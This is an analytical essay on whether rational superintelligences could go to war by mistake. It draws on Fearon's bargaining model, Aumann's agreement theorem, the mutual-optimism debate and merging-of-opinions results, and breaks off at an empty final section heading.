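# Would rational superintelligences ever fight because of a mistake? The argument and the evidence

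## The claim and the model of war behind it

The bargaining model of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province, and either could try to take it by force. Both lose something by fighting, whoever wins, so both would be better off with a settlement that gave each about what it could expect to gain from the war. Theorists try to explain why the two sides missed that settlement or failed to keep it. Political scientists built the model for states, and people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have since used it to ask whether superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, would ever fight one another, and whether they would do so by mistake.

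A common answer is that they would not, because mistakes about war come from bad reasoning and a superintelligence reasons well. This answer can mean two things. The strong claim is that sufficiently rational agents never fight at all, because they agree on how the fight would go and divide the stakes accordingly. The narrow claim is that sufficiently capable agents may fight, but never because their beliefs are biased or badly reasoned. A war between two perfect reasoners would refute the strong claim but not the narrow one. Misperception here means a mistaken belief about the other side or the likely outcome that the agent's own evidence, properly used, would not support. It includes errors from ignoring a known fact, but not wrong guesses made because a fact was missing.

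### The puzzle and the bargaining range

In a handbook chapter, Baliga and Sjostrom quote an early statement of the puzzle by the economists Brito and Intriligator, who observed in 1985 that both sides in a war would usually do better if the expected loser paid off the expected victor instead. The balance of power therefore cannot explain a war by itself, since it would explain the terms of a peace equally well.

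Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that if a war costs anything, both sides would have been better off with the same final outcome and no war, and they know this before the war starts. An explanation of war between rational sides therefore has to identify what stopped them from agreeing in advance to something both would have preferred. Many historians would answer that leaders often want their wars, as costly but worthwhile gambles, but Fearon replies that this leaves out the alternative of reaching the same outcome without fighting.

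His model treats the thing in dispute as a line from 0 to 1, with a share x for A and 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, so A's expected value from war is p − cA and B's is 1 − p − cB. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected amount. A therefore prefers any settlement with x greater than p − cA to war. B prefers any settlement with 1 − x greater than 1 − p − cB, which means x less than p + cB. Every x between p − cA and p + cB is better than war for both sides. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

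Fearon illustrates the model with two players who may keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The costs in this model, cA and cB, are relative to what the sides might gain, so even a devastating war has low costs if the prize is large enough. People who imagine disputes between superintelligences tend to imagine enormous prizes, sometimes the whole reachable universe, so cA and cB may be small in those disputes.

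The result needs few assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, whatever either side believes. Neither side may be so fond of gambling that it prefers a coin flip for everything to a certain half (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception). The stakes must be divisible finely enough that some split falls inside the range. Each side must be a single actor, which leaves out leaders who collect the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the harm. Fearon thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice but sets them aside.

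### When disagreement removes the range

Suppose now that the sides disagree about who would win. A gives itself a chance p, and B gives itself a chance r. If both were right, p and r would sum to 1. A will accept nothing below p − cA, and B nothing below r − cB. Both minimum demands fit inside the whole only if they sum to 1 or less, so no deal exists when

p + r − 1 > cA + cB.

The left-hand side is the amount by which the two players jointly overrate their chances, and the right-hand side is the total cost of the war. In the $100 example, if each player is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Milder overconfidence can narrow the range of acceptable splits without eliminating it. If each player puts its chances at 65%, each demands at least $45, which leaves a range of $10 instead of the original $40. At 75%, each demands at least $55,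 and no split satisfies both.

| Cost of war to each side, as a share of the stakes | Average confidence in victory above which no deal exists |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% |
| 0.10 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 51% |

A bargaining range therefore exists as long as the two sides' average error in their own favour is no larger than their average cost of war, measured as a share of the stakes. When war costs little, small errors are enough to remove the range. With even odds and a cost to each side of one hundredth of the stakes, it disappears once each side overrates its chance of winning by more than one percentage point. If the two costs together equal the whole value of the stakes, no amount of overconfidence can remove the range, because p + r never exceeds 2.

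Fearon finds three possible sources of such a disagreement. Emotion may bias the estimates, as when leaders believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", though many scholars read him as offering a rationalist theory of war. The complexity of the world may also lead analysts in different countries to different conclusions about the same weapons and tactics. Or one side may have private information, something about its strength or willingness to fight that the other does not know.

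He argues that only private information can explain how fully rational sides disagree. He relies here on John Harsanyi's doctrine that rational agents with the same information hold the same beliefs, from which Robert Aumann derived that they cannot knowingly agree to disagree. He calls complexity an entirely plausible source of conflicting estimates, but he classes it as bounded rationality, the reasoning of agents with limited ability to work things out. So if two calm and honest general staffs study identical files, analyze the same battle differently and go to war over the difference, he would not count it as a war between fully rational sides. Much of the later argument about AI depends on this classification.

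### What can still go wrong between rational sides

Fearon argues that private information can lead to war because the sides have reasons to lie about it. Otherwise they could tell each other what they know and find a deal that both prefer. Suppose that A decides how much to grab after hearing B announce what it would fight for. Whatever B's real resolve, B does best to make the announcement that leads to the smallest grab. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German state secretary, Jagow, had written to London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly signals such as mobilising troops are easier to believe, but they can themselves raise the risk of war. A side that cannot learn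 the other's true costs of fighting may rationally demand enough to risk war.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits the disagreement condition well. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those estimates sum to nearly 1.5, so no deal existed unless the two sides' combined costs of war came to almost half the value of the stakes. Fearon traces much of the gap to things that Japan knew and Russia did not. Japan's far better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and Japanese leaders knew what a decade of reform had done for their largely untested army. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe it.

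But as Fearon himself points out, a rational side should distrust its own estimate when it knows the other side has information it lacks, and Russian leaders seem to have done little of that. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who describes many Russians' view of the Japanese military as "derisory". Misperception probably contributed to the war along with the missing information, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

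A commitment problem arises when a settlement that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. The standard case is preventive war between a declining power and a rising one. The rising power does not want to fight while it is still weak and would promise to be generous later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining power may therefore attack while it can, even if the two agree exactly on the odds of victory, now and in every future year. Fearon also attributes pre-emptive war and some wars over strategic territory to commitment problems.

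The remaining possibility is that the prize cannot be divided. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle but doubts that it does in practice. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold, but rivals can usually add money, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to hand out construction contracts without a war. In 2006, Robert Powell argued that even when a prize cannot be divided, both sides would prefer beforehand a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of its costs. But the loser of the draw could refuse to give up the prize and fight after all, so Powell concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. That fits with the abstract of Fearon's 1995 paper, where he counts "essentially just two mechanisms" that can explain war on strictly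 rationalist terms.

### The argument about AI

Carried over to AI, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Fighting destroys value, so some settlement exists that both agents prefer to a fight.
2. Ideally rational agents miss or lose such a settlement only because of private information that they have reason to hide or distort, because they cannot bind themselves to agreements, or because nobody can divide the stakes.
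3. Any other path to a fight, such as wishful thinking or a botched estimate of the odds, involves a defect in reasoning.
4. Sufficiently capable AI agents have no such defects.
5. Therefore sufficiently capable AI agents never fight through misperception.
6. Sufficiently capable AI agents can also check each other's private information, bind themselves to agreements, and divide or raffle any prize.
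7. Therefore they never fight.

The narrow claim is line 5. The strong claim also needs line 6, which concerns what agents can verify and promise rather than how well they think.

A blunt defence of the strong claim comes from an online debate that began in June 2017. It followed *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a mathematical post about when a program can accept another program as its successor, and started from the suggestion that trusting a successor and trusting a rival are basically the same problem. One participant thought that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because each could fake the source code it sent to prove its intentions. Another replied that war wastes resources, so it happens only when two agents expect different outcomes from it, and then at least one of them holds a false belief that harms it. This participant argued that sufficiently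 rational agents would agree on how the war was likely to go and trade resources in that proportion.

On Fearon's account, war does not imply that the two sides hold different beliefs, because a commitment problem can lead to war even when they agree on the odds. A participant who knew his paper raised both of his mechanisms in reply. The defender answered the worry about secrets by proposing that the agents simulate the war, or fight it in one percent of the universe, after binding themselves to accept the result. If A had a secret advantage that disclosure would waste, B could bind itself to give A a larger share if some check confirmed the advantage. The objectors replied that A gives something away merely by revealing that it has a secret, and that B may be unable to show that its promise is binding without opening its own code and exposing its own secrets. The two might then have to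 hand everything to a neutral arbiter before they could start to bargain, and an agent with a good enough secret might prefer to fight. One objector suspected that agents who lacked enough information to avoid fighting would also refuse the exchange that would supply it.

Someone also asked what happens if the agents start from different probabilities, so that they would still disagree after sharing all their information. The defender proposed treating such agents as having the same probabilities but different concerns, which they can trade over. For example, an agent that gives heads a 90% chance makes the same choices as one that gives heads 50% and cares nine times as much about what happens after heads as after tails. Another participant noted that this works for making choices but doesn't help with forecasting. It also doesn't solve the problem of secrets.

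Other objections questioned the model's assumptions. A superintelligence may have parts, and one part might start a war if it could take the gains and leave the losses to the rest. Some goals are hard to divide, such as one agent's wish for the other's death. And if an agent's share depends on the damage it could do, it has a reason to arm before it bargains. The defender replied that the agents would take the threat of an arms race into account and avoid it.

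When pressed, the defender explained that "sufficiently rational" meant something close to the mathematical ideal, including the ability to bind oneself in advance, and that an agent that predictably failed to secure a mutual benefit did not qualify. The defender also granted that bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem on which almost nobody had made progress in a decade. Defining the term this way makes the strong claim hard to refute, but only because the definition assumes the commitment power that line 6 was supposed to establish. It gives no reason to expect a more capable system to have that power.

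Agents that can bind themselves can still end up fighting. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in a taxonomy of how advanced AI systems could end up in costly conflict, kept private information and commitment problems from Fearon's list and added miscoordination. If two agents know each other's strength and goals exactly, and each can bind itself irrevocably, both might commit at the same moment to demanding 60% of the stakes. Their demands would then be incompatible and they would fight, though neither misjudged its odds of winning. The defender of the strong claim relied on the ability to commit to prevent war, but here that ability helps cause it.

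### Why the narrow claim depends on capability

None of these objections weakens the narrow claim. An agent may reason without fault and still lack a fact, be unable to trust a promise, or have committed to an incompatible demand. For ideally rational agents, the narrow claim is true by definition. Misperception is a mistaken belief that the agent's evidence, properly used, would not support, and an ideally rational agent uses its evidence properly. No observation could refute this, and we can learn nothing about any machine from it.

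The argument therefore depends on line 4, the step from "ideally rational" to "sufficiently capable". Some people doubt this step because they expect superintelligences to be more advanced successors of present language models, and think that the way developers train such models is a better guide to how they would bargain than the assumption of perfect play. If we instead accept perfect rationality as a limit, we can use the disagreement condition to work out how close to it an agent must come. If each side overestimates its chance of winning by five percentage points on average, this leaves a bargaining range when war would cost each side a fifth of the stakes, but eliminates it when war would cost each a hundredth. Unbiased errors can also eliminate the range, because both sides will still overestimate their chances in some disputes.

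People who defend line 4 often appeal to calibration. An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives probability x happen a share x of the time, so about seventy of every hundred events it calls 70% likely occur. An agent can be calibrated without detailed knowledge, and two calibrated agents can disagree. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. One forecaster says 30% every morning and is perfectly calibrated. Another has a satellite feed and says 90% on a quarter of mornings and 10% on the rest. It rains at those rates, which average to 30%, so she is perfectly calibrated too. On a morning when the satellite shows a front coming in, the first forecaster says 30% and the second says 90%.

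The same can happen with war. Suppose A and B face a long series of disputes, and A would win half of them if they fought every one. B, knowing only this, always gives itself a 50% chance. A also knows whether its secret weapon is ready, so it correctly gives itself a 90% chance in the half of disputes where the weapon is ready and 10% in the rest. Both are calibrated over the whole series. When the weapon is ready, p is 0.9 and r is 0.5, so the two sides jointly overrate themselves by 0.4, and if war costs each of them 0.15 of the stakes, no deal exists on those estimates. When the weapon is not ready, there is ample room for a deal. Wars therefore break out only when the weapon is ready, and B wins one in ten of them. A better reasoner in B's place would take A's refusal of an even split as a sign that the weapon was ready, and would lower its 50% before choosing to fight. But B can be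 calibrated over the whole series without making that inference.

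## Theorems about rational agents who share information

In that example B went wrong because it learned nothing from A's refusal of an even split. Game theorists have studied inferences of this kind since the 1970s, and one of their theorems seems to support the strong claim. If two rational agents start from the same probabilities and each knows what the other believes, they cannot disagree about anything, including who would win a fight, and this removes one reason to fight.

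### Same information, same beliefs

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi analysed games whose players lack information about one another. He assumed that the players begin with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities for everything that might be true, and that each then learns something the others do not. The underlying idea, which Robert Aumann later named the Harsanyi doctrine, is that rational agents hold different beliefs only because they have learned different things.

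Aumann's theorem, from his 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree*, also covers agents with different information. If two agents have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal, even if the agents have quite different evidence and never share it.

A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis described this idea in 1969. If two generals secretly intercept the same telegram, both know what it says, but its contents are not common knowledge because neither knows that the other has read it.

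The proof compares two averages. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts the chance of rain at 70% and Bob puts it at 40%. We can group all the situations that this common knowledge leaves open by what Alice would have learned in each. Her estimate is 70% in every group, or it would not be common knowledge, so her average over all the groups is also 70%. Grouping the same situations by what Bob would have learned gives an average of 40%. But Alice and Bob have a common prior, which gives rain a single probability over those situations, so the two averages cannot differ.

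People's estimates can also converge as they announce them. Someone draws a card from a set numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. The card is the 1.

1. Alice knows that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so she says one third.
2. Bob knows that it is a 1, 2, 3 or 4. Alice's answer rules out only cards above 6, which he had already ruled out, so he says one half.
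3. Alice learns nothing new from this and says one third again.
4. Bob now reasons that if the card were a 4, Alice would have known it was 4, 5 or 6. His answer of one half would have ruled out the 5 and the 6, and she would have been certain. She was not, so the card is not a 4, and Bob lowers his estimate to one third.

Bob changes his estimate because Alice did not change hers. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges like this end in agreement after a finite number of rounds, if the number of possible situations is finite. The agreed estimate need not reflect everything the two know. If each tosses a coin in private and they estimate the chance that the coins match, both say one half and never change their estimates, although they could find the answer by telling each other how their coins landed. This hardly matters for avoiding war, because a shared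 estimate of the odds leaves a bargaining range even if the estimate is poor.

It matters much more that Alice and Bob answer honestly. Two sides in a crisis have reasons to overstate their strength, as Fearon pointed out, so announcements alone will not make their true estimates common knowledge.

### The dispute over the common prior

Stephen Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), argued that rationality does not require a common prior. Under the usual theories of rational belief, an agent must hold consistent probabilities and revise them correctly when evidence arrives, but the theories don't specify which probabilities to begin with. Suppose A has a new weapon that nobody has used in battle. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war with this weapon, and B thinks A's chance is 30%. Neither has any evidence that the other lacks, so exchanging estimates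 gives neither a reason to change its own. Each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so no deal is acceptable to both unless their combined losses from fighting would be at least 40% of the value of the stakes.

Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998. A prior is supposed to describe what agents believed before they learned anything, but for most agents there was no such time. The theorist invents the prior to represent agents' current beliefs. Gul therefore asked what it could mean to require two people to have the same prior.

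Aumann replied that the assumption does have a meaning for present beliefs. In a model with finitely many possible situations, the agents' beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet that all of them would expect to profit from in every situation. A and B fail this test, since each would bet on its own victory at even money, and a bookmaker could charge both of them a fee. Aumann also saw no rational basis for two people who had always received the same information to hold different probabilities. A critic can answer that each bettor's beliefs may be consistent, and that the bet is just another way of describing their disagreement.

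The strong claim holds only if Aumann's side of this dispute is right, because it assumes that rational agents agree on how a fight would go. The narrow claim doesn't depend on this. If A and B disagree because each reasons correctly from a different starting point, neither has misperceived anything.

Two AI systems with different training might lack a common prior even if we count everything that happened to them in training as information. Developers also choose a system's design and training method, and these choices affect what it concludes from a given set of data. It is hard to see such choices as evidence that one system could pass to another.

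### Why two optimists should not fight

A side's decision to fight might reveal what it believes even if talk cannot. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses this idea to argue against the common explanation that wars happen because both sides expect to do well.

In one dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. Someone who ignores the other player's reasoning would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice knows that Bob will not play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons in the same way, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only the 6, but two players who both hold a 6 tie and lose their fees, so neither ever agrees to play.

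In the model of war that follows, A and B have private information about their strength, and their chances of winning sum to 1. Fey and Ramsay prove that no war happens in equilibrium, meaning when each side's plan is the best reply to the other's, under three conditions:

- Both sides know that war is inefficient, because it costs more than a settlement.
- War happens only if both sides choose it, and either can have the settlement instead.
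- When war is about to happen, this is self-evident to both.

The proof uses the same kind of average as Aumann's. In every situation where war would break out, A must expect at least as much from fighting, after costs, as from settling, or it would have settled. A therefore expects this on average across all those situations, and so does B. But their chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. If war costs anything, it cannot be at least as good as the settlement for both on average.

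Fey and Ramsay then let the two sides reason badly. A leader may notice a warning when it arrives but conclude nothing when no warning comes, or may ignore bad news. The no-war result still holds as long as neither side ever rules out the truth and, for any two sets of situations that a side might consider possible, either the sets do not overlap or one contains the other.

They give an example of a fault that breaks the second requirement. The sides might fight in three situations, with relative weights of 2, 3 and 2, and A would win only in the middle one. In the first situation, A thinks it is in the first or the middle one. In the last, it thinks it is in the middle or the last. In the middle one, it knows where it is. A therefore never rules out the one situation in which it would win, and always gives itself at least a 60% chance, although it would win only three times in seven. B cannot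 tell the three situations apart and correctly gives itself four chances in seven, about 57%. If war costs each side 0.05 and the settlement is an even split, both prefer to fight.

Differing priors can have the same effect as flawed reasoning. For every game between flawed reasoners with a common prior, there is an equivalent game between faultless reasoners with different priors, in which the same actions are best, and vice versa. So the no-war result still holds under some differences in priors, while others allow war. Fey and Ramsay prefer to describe the problem as flawed reasoning, because that at least explains where the disagreement came from.

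### Who can keep the peace

The second condition, that either side can have the settlement instead of war, drew the main objection. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), describe a case in which neither side has secrets. The odds are even and war would cost each side a quarter of the stakes, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would rather fight, but A chooses the settlement, and the rules of the model hold B to it. They conclude that peace in this model comes from the power to impose a settlement, not from what anyone believes. They argue in their *Online Appendix* (2010) that, with such a power, Saddam Hussein could have defeated the 2003 invasion of Iraq by declining to fight it.

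Fey and Ramsay adapted a result about trade, which holds that two rational people cannot both knowingly expect to gain from a purely speculative deal. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a trader can always refuse a deal and keep what she has, whereas a country cannot decline to be attacked. The incentives to reveal information also differ. A trader with good private news wants to hide it, while the strong side in a crisis wants the other to know that it is strong. But a weak side also wants to look strong, so a threat to fight reveals much less than an agreement to trade.

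The no-war result also holds only if settlement terms do not depend on how the sides behaved beforehand. In their appendix, Slantchev and Tarar let one side gain a tiny advantage if the other asks for talks first. However small the advantage, a side that is confident enough that the other is weak will stand firm to get it, which makes war possible again.

Fey and Ramsay wanted a setting in which mutual optimism was the only possible cause of war. They said they did not mean their conditions to describe real crises, and they did not claim that private information was unimportant. So the theorem does not rule out war between rational sides in general, and the next example describes such a war.

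### Choosing a risk of war

Suppose A and B agree that each would win a war half the time, and that war would cost A 0.1 of the stakes. Only B knows what war would cost B, but A knows that this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4 of the stakes. A makes one demand, and if B refuses, they fight.

War is worth 0.4 to A. To B it is worth 0.5 minus B's cost, so B accepts a demand of x only if its cost is at least x − 0.5. If x lies between 0.5 and 0.9, B refuses with probability (x − 0.5)/0.4. On average A gets

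x(0.9 − x)/0.4 + 0.4(x − 0.5)/0.4,

where the first term comes from the settlements and the second from the wars. This is largest when x = 0.65.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A could guarantee peace by asking for half, but it does better by asking for 0.65 and accepting a 37.5% chance of war. A is perfectly calibrated, since war occurs in 37.5% of such disputes, as it expects. Neither side has made a mistake, and they agree exactly on the odds of victory, yet they sometimes fight. This refutes the strong claim for any two agents that can keep such a secret and hold to a final demand, but it doesn't affect the narrow claim.

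Slantchev and Tarar count this trade-off between a better deal and a risk of war as one way that mutual optimism leads to fighting. In their version, only B knows how strong it is. A makes a small offer when it thinks B is probably weak, and war follows if B is strong. They call both sides optimistic in that case.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that B cannot be optimistic about the odds if it knows them. They also think the definition is close to circular, because it counts A as optimistic exactly when A is confident enough to make the risky offer. If A has even a slight secret of its own, a weak B will sometimes refuse the offer too, and war no longer coincides with optimism on both sides. Fey and Ramsay compare the usual explanation of war to seeing two students in a lit office and concluding that it takes two people to turn on a light. They instead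 define mutual optimism as a case where the two sides' hopes leave no bargaining range. This cannot happen when the only secret is a cost, and an even split would have suited both A and B in the example above. The two pairs disagree about what to call such wars, but both accept that rational sides with secrets can fight.

One might object that A should lower its demand once B refuses, because A then knows that B's cost is below 0.15 and would do better to take half than to fight. Fey and Ramsay think that many models produce war only because their rules forbid such a revision. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could have any of several degrees of strength, a refusal tells A only that B is not the weakest kind, and A may rationally take another risk with its next offer. They add that if A could always reopen the talks and so put off the war, it would never have to concede anything, even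 to a B that would rather fight than accept the present division.

A also has reason not to lower its demand after a refusal, because B would refuse even when war would harm it greatly if it expected a better offer to follow. A's demand of 0.65 therefore works only if B believes it is final. An AI that could bind itself to a demand would find it easier to make demands like this.

Rational sides can fight even when both expect war to leave them worse off. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) consider two countries that can each keep half of the stakes or attack. Each country has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden vulnerability. A country without one beats a vulnerable country 65% of the time, and all other wars are even. A country without a vulnerability therefore expects to win 55% of the time. If war costs it 10% of the stakes, war is worth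 45% of them, which is less than the half it already has.

But suppose that every sound country plans to attack. A sound country's own decision then matters only if the other side does not attack, which means the other side is vulnerable. War against a vulnerable country is worth 0.55, so the sound country attacks. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. In another equilibrium, nobody attacks. The countries in this model cannot talk or bargain, which better-placed agents would surely do, but war can happen without any false belief or difference in priors.

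Political scientists have not settled whether mutual optimism can explain war between rational countries. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, concludes that it can, because countries find it so hard to infer an enemy's motives. In the dice game the only reason to play is a high number, but a country may stand firm either because it is strong or because it thinks the other side has already decided on war, so its firmness is weaker evidence of strength.

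### Showing everything

Since these wars depend on secrets, a defender of the strong claim can answer that superintelligences would show each other everything. According to an argument economists call unraveling, they might do so without any agreement. Suppose B can prove its cost of war to A, and the two then split what they save by not fighting. In the example above, B would get 0.55 of the stakes if its cost were 0, and 0.35 if its cost were 0.4.

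If no B proved its cost, A would assume the average of 0.2 and offer B 0.45. Any B with a cost below 0.2 would do better by proving it. A would then know that a B that proved nothing had a cost between 0.2 and 0.4, so it would assume an average of 0.3 and offer 0.40. Every B with a cost below 0.3 would now do better by proving it. This continues until only the B with the highest cost has nothing to gain from proving it. A then knows every B's cost, and no war occurs.

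This works only under several conditions. B must be able to prove its cost easily, and A must know that it can, since otherwise B's silence might only mean that it has no proof. The proof must not weaken B, as it would if B had to reveal how a secret weapon works. B must also gain from being believed. If A makes a final demand, as in the table above, it will take everything that B saves by avoiding war. If B's cost is 0.05, it gets 0.45 by fighting. If it proves that cost, A demands 0.55 and leaves it the same 0.45. B then has a reason to stay silent and fight if disclosure involves even the slightest expense or danger.

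In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton studied agents that can make revealing a secret conditional on the other agent's commitment to respond in an agreed way, such as by accepting a certain settlement and not exploiting what it learns. The paper proves that efficient outcomes, which are peaceful in a dispute like this one, can then be equilibria, provided that each side gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to punish it for refusing. It also shows how programs that read each other's code could come close to such equilibria.

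DiGiovanni and Clifton's result shows that the conditional promises that the defender of the strong claim proposed in the 2017 online debate are coherent. But each agent must be able to verify the other's commitments and disclosures, and the objectors in that debate doubted that agents could do this. The theorem also shows only that peaceful equilibria exist. The agents still have to settle on the same one, and some are much better for A than for B.

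### What the theorems leave to observation

These theorems show what follows if two agents have a common prior, reason without fault or can verify each other's promises. Capability does not appear in any of them, so they give no reason to expect that a more capable system will meet any of these conditions.

The theorems would still help narrow down the causes if two AI systems did fight. If it was common knowledge that they disagreed about the odds, either their priors differed or at least one of them had reasoned badly. A difference in priors is compatible with the narrow claim, but a war that sufficiently capable agents fought because of bad reasoning would refute it. Because Fey and Ramsay's two kinds of game are equivalent, we might not be able to tell which had happened from the systems' choices alone. We would also need to know what evidence each system had and how it arrived at its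 beliefs.

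## Theorems about learning from shared evidence

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, which two AI systems may lack. A defender of the strong claim can reply that their priors stop mattering once both systems have seen enough of the same evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage argued for something like this in 1954. If an agent revises its probabilities correctly and did not start by giving the truth a probability of zero, it will eventually learn the truth from evidence that bears on the question. Two such agents would therefore come to agree, even if their priors were very different.

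### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about merging of opinions, the convergence of two agents' forecasts as they observe the same evidence. Both agents watch one endless series of observations and update their probabilities after each one using Bayes' rule. Blackwell and Dubins measured disagreement by the largest gap between the agents' probabilities for any event, including events that depend on the whole future of the series. If neither agent gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, each assigns probability 1 at the outset to this gap shrinking to zero.

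Mathematicians call the condition absolute continuity. It can hold even when one agent gives an event a 99% probability and the other gives it 1%. But it fails if one agent gives an event a one-in-a-million probability and the other gives it zero.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, has an example of such a failure. Two agents watch the same coin. One is certain that it lands heads 30% of the time, and the other is certain of 75%. Both give every finite run of flips some probability, but each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads that the other expects. Neither ever changes its estimate, so their forecasts for the next flip stay 45 points apart however long they watch. If heads stood for a victory by A, and A expected 75%, no deal would suit both sides unless their combined losses from war were at least 45% of the stakes.

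Two sides that see the same evidence can keep disagreeing even if only one of them has ruled out the truth. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning could be anything from 0% to 100%, while B assumes that A's chance is at most 50%. If A wins 70% of their wars, A's forecast of its chance approaches 70%, while B's approaches 50%.

Whether B has misperceived depends on what counts as using evidence properly. B has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and given B's starting beliefs, the evidence supports B's conclusion. Yet most people would say that someone who has watched A win 700 wars out of 1,000 and still calls the odds even is not using the evidence properly. If proper use includes giving up a refuted assumption, B has misperceived, but Bayes' rule alone gives B no way to do better. The narrow claim then needs agents that can not only update correctly but also notice when their whole set of hypotheses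 is wrong.

### Agreeing and being right

Bayesian consistency means that an agent's beliefs converge on the truth as it gathers data, whether or not anyone else shares those beliefs. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that an agent with a prior over an unknown quantity will eventually concentrate its belief on the true value, provided that unlimited data would identify that value. This can fail for some values, but the agent's prior gives them a total probability of zero.

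Those exceptions can be values that the agent had seemed to take seriously. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied an agent that estimates a fixed quantity from noisy measurements without knowing the pattern of the noise. That pattern could take any shape, so the agent has infinitely many things to learn at once. For some true patterns its estimate can fail to settle on the right answer, even though its prior gave some probability to every neighbourhood of that answer. Predicting how a rival AI would fight seems closer to this problem than to estimating the bias of a coin, because the rival's behaviour could also take endlessly many forms.

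Theorems of Doob's kind prove that Bayesian agents are certain they will find the truth, which is weaker than proving that they will find it. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this objection in 1980, and Nielsen and Stewart recall it in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. If the actual course of events belongs to a set that an agent gave probability zero, such a theorem does not cover what happens to that agent.

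### How many wars it takes

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also gives no speed. To see how speed matters, we can again let a coin stand for a series of wars, with heads as a victory for A. A common way to represent beliefs about a coin of unknown bias is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). An agent with these beliefs expects heads with probability

(a + heads seen) / (a + b + flips seen),

as if it had already watched a heads and b tails. Suppose B starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely, and A starts with Beta(20, 5), a firm opinion that it will win about 80% of the time. In truth the odds are even, and A wins exactly half of the wars.

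| Wars so far | B's estimate of A's chance | A's estimate | Combined cost of war, as a share of the stakes, above which a deal exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.7% |

Both agents satisfy absolute continuity, and their estimates converge. But if each side loses one hundredth of the stakes in each war, they need about 350 wars before their estimates are close enough for a deal. Two rivals will fight a few wars at most, and the first may destroy one of them.

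Once the two sides' disagreement is smaller than what they would together lose in a war, they settle and stop producing this kind of evidence. The remaining disagreement could again prevent a settlement if a new weapon reduced those losses.

Forecasts of the distant future converge more slowly than forecasts of the next event. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts with Beta(1, 8) and an optimist who starts with Beta(8, 1), watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart, but their probabilities for some long-run events, such as the final share of heads exceeding a particular figure, differ by 23 points. This larger gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes about four times as many flips. Only the next forecast matters for a single war, so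 the faster rate applies.

QuantEcon also ran the simulation with many different coins. Convergence was slowest for coins that landed heads fewer than four times in a thousand, because the optimist initially thought such coins almost impossible. An agent that initially gives the truth a tiny probability will learn it eventually, but may need a very long time.

### How much agreement the theorem presupposes

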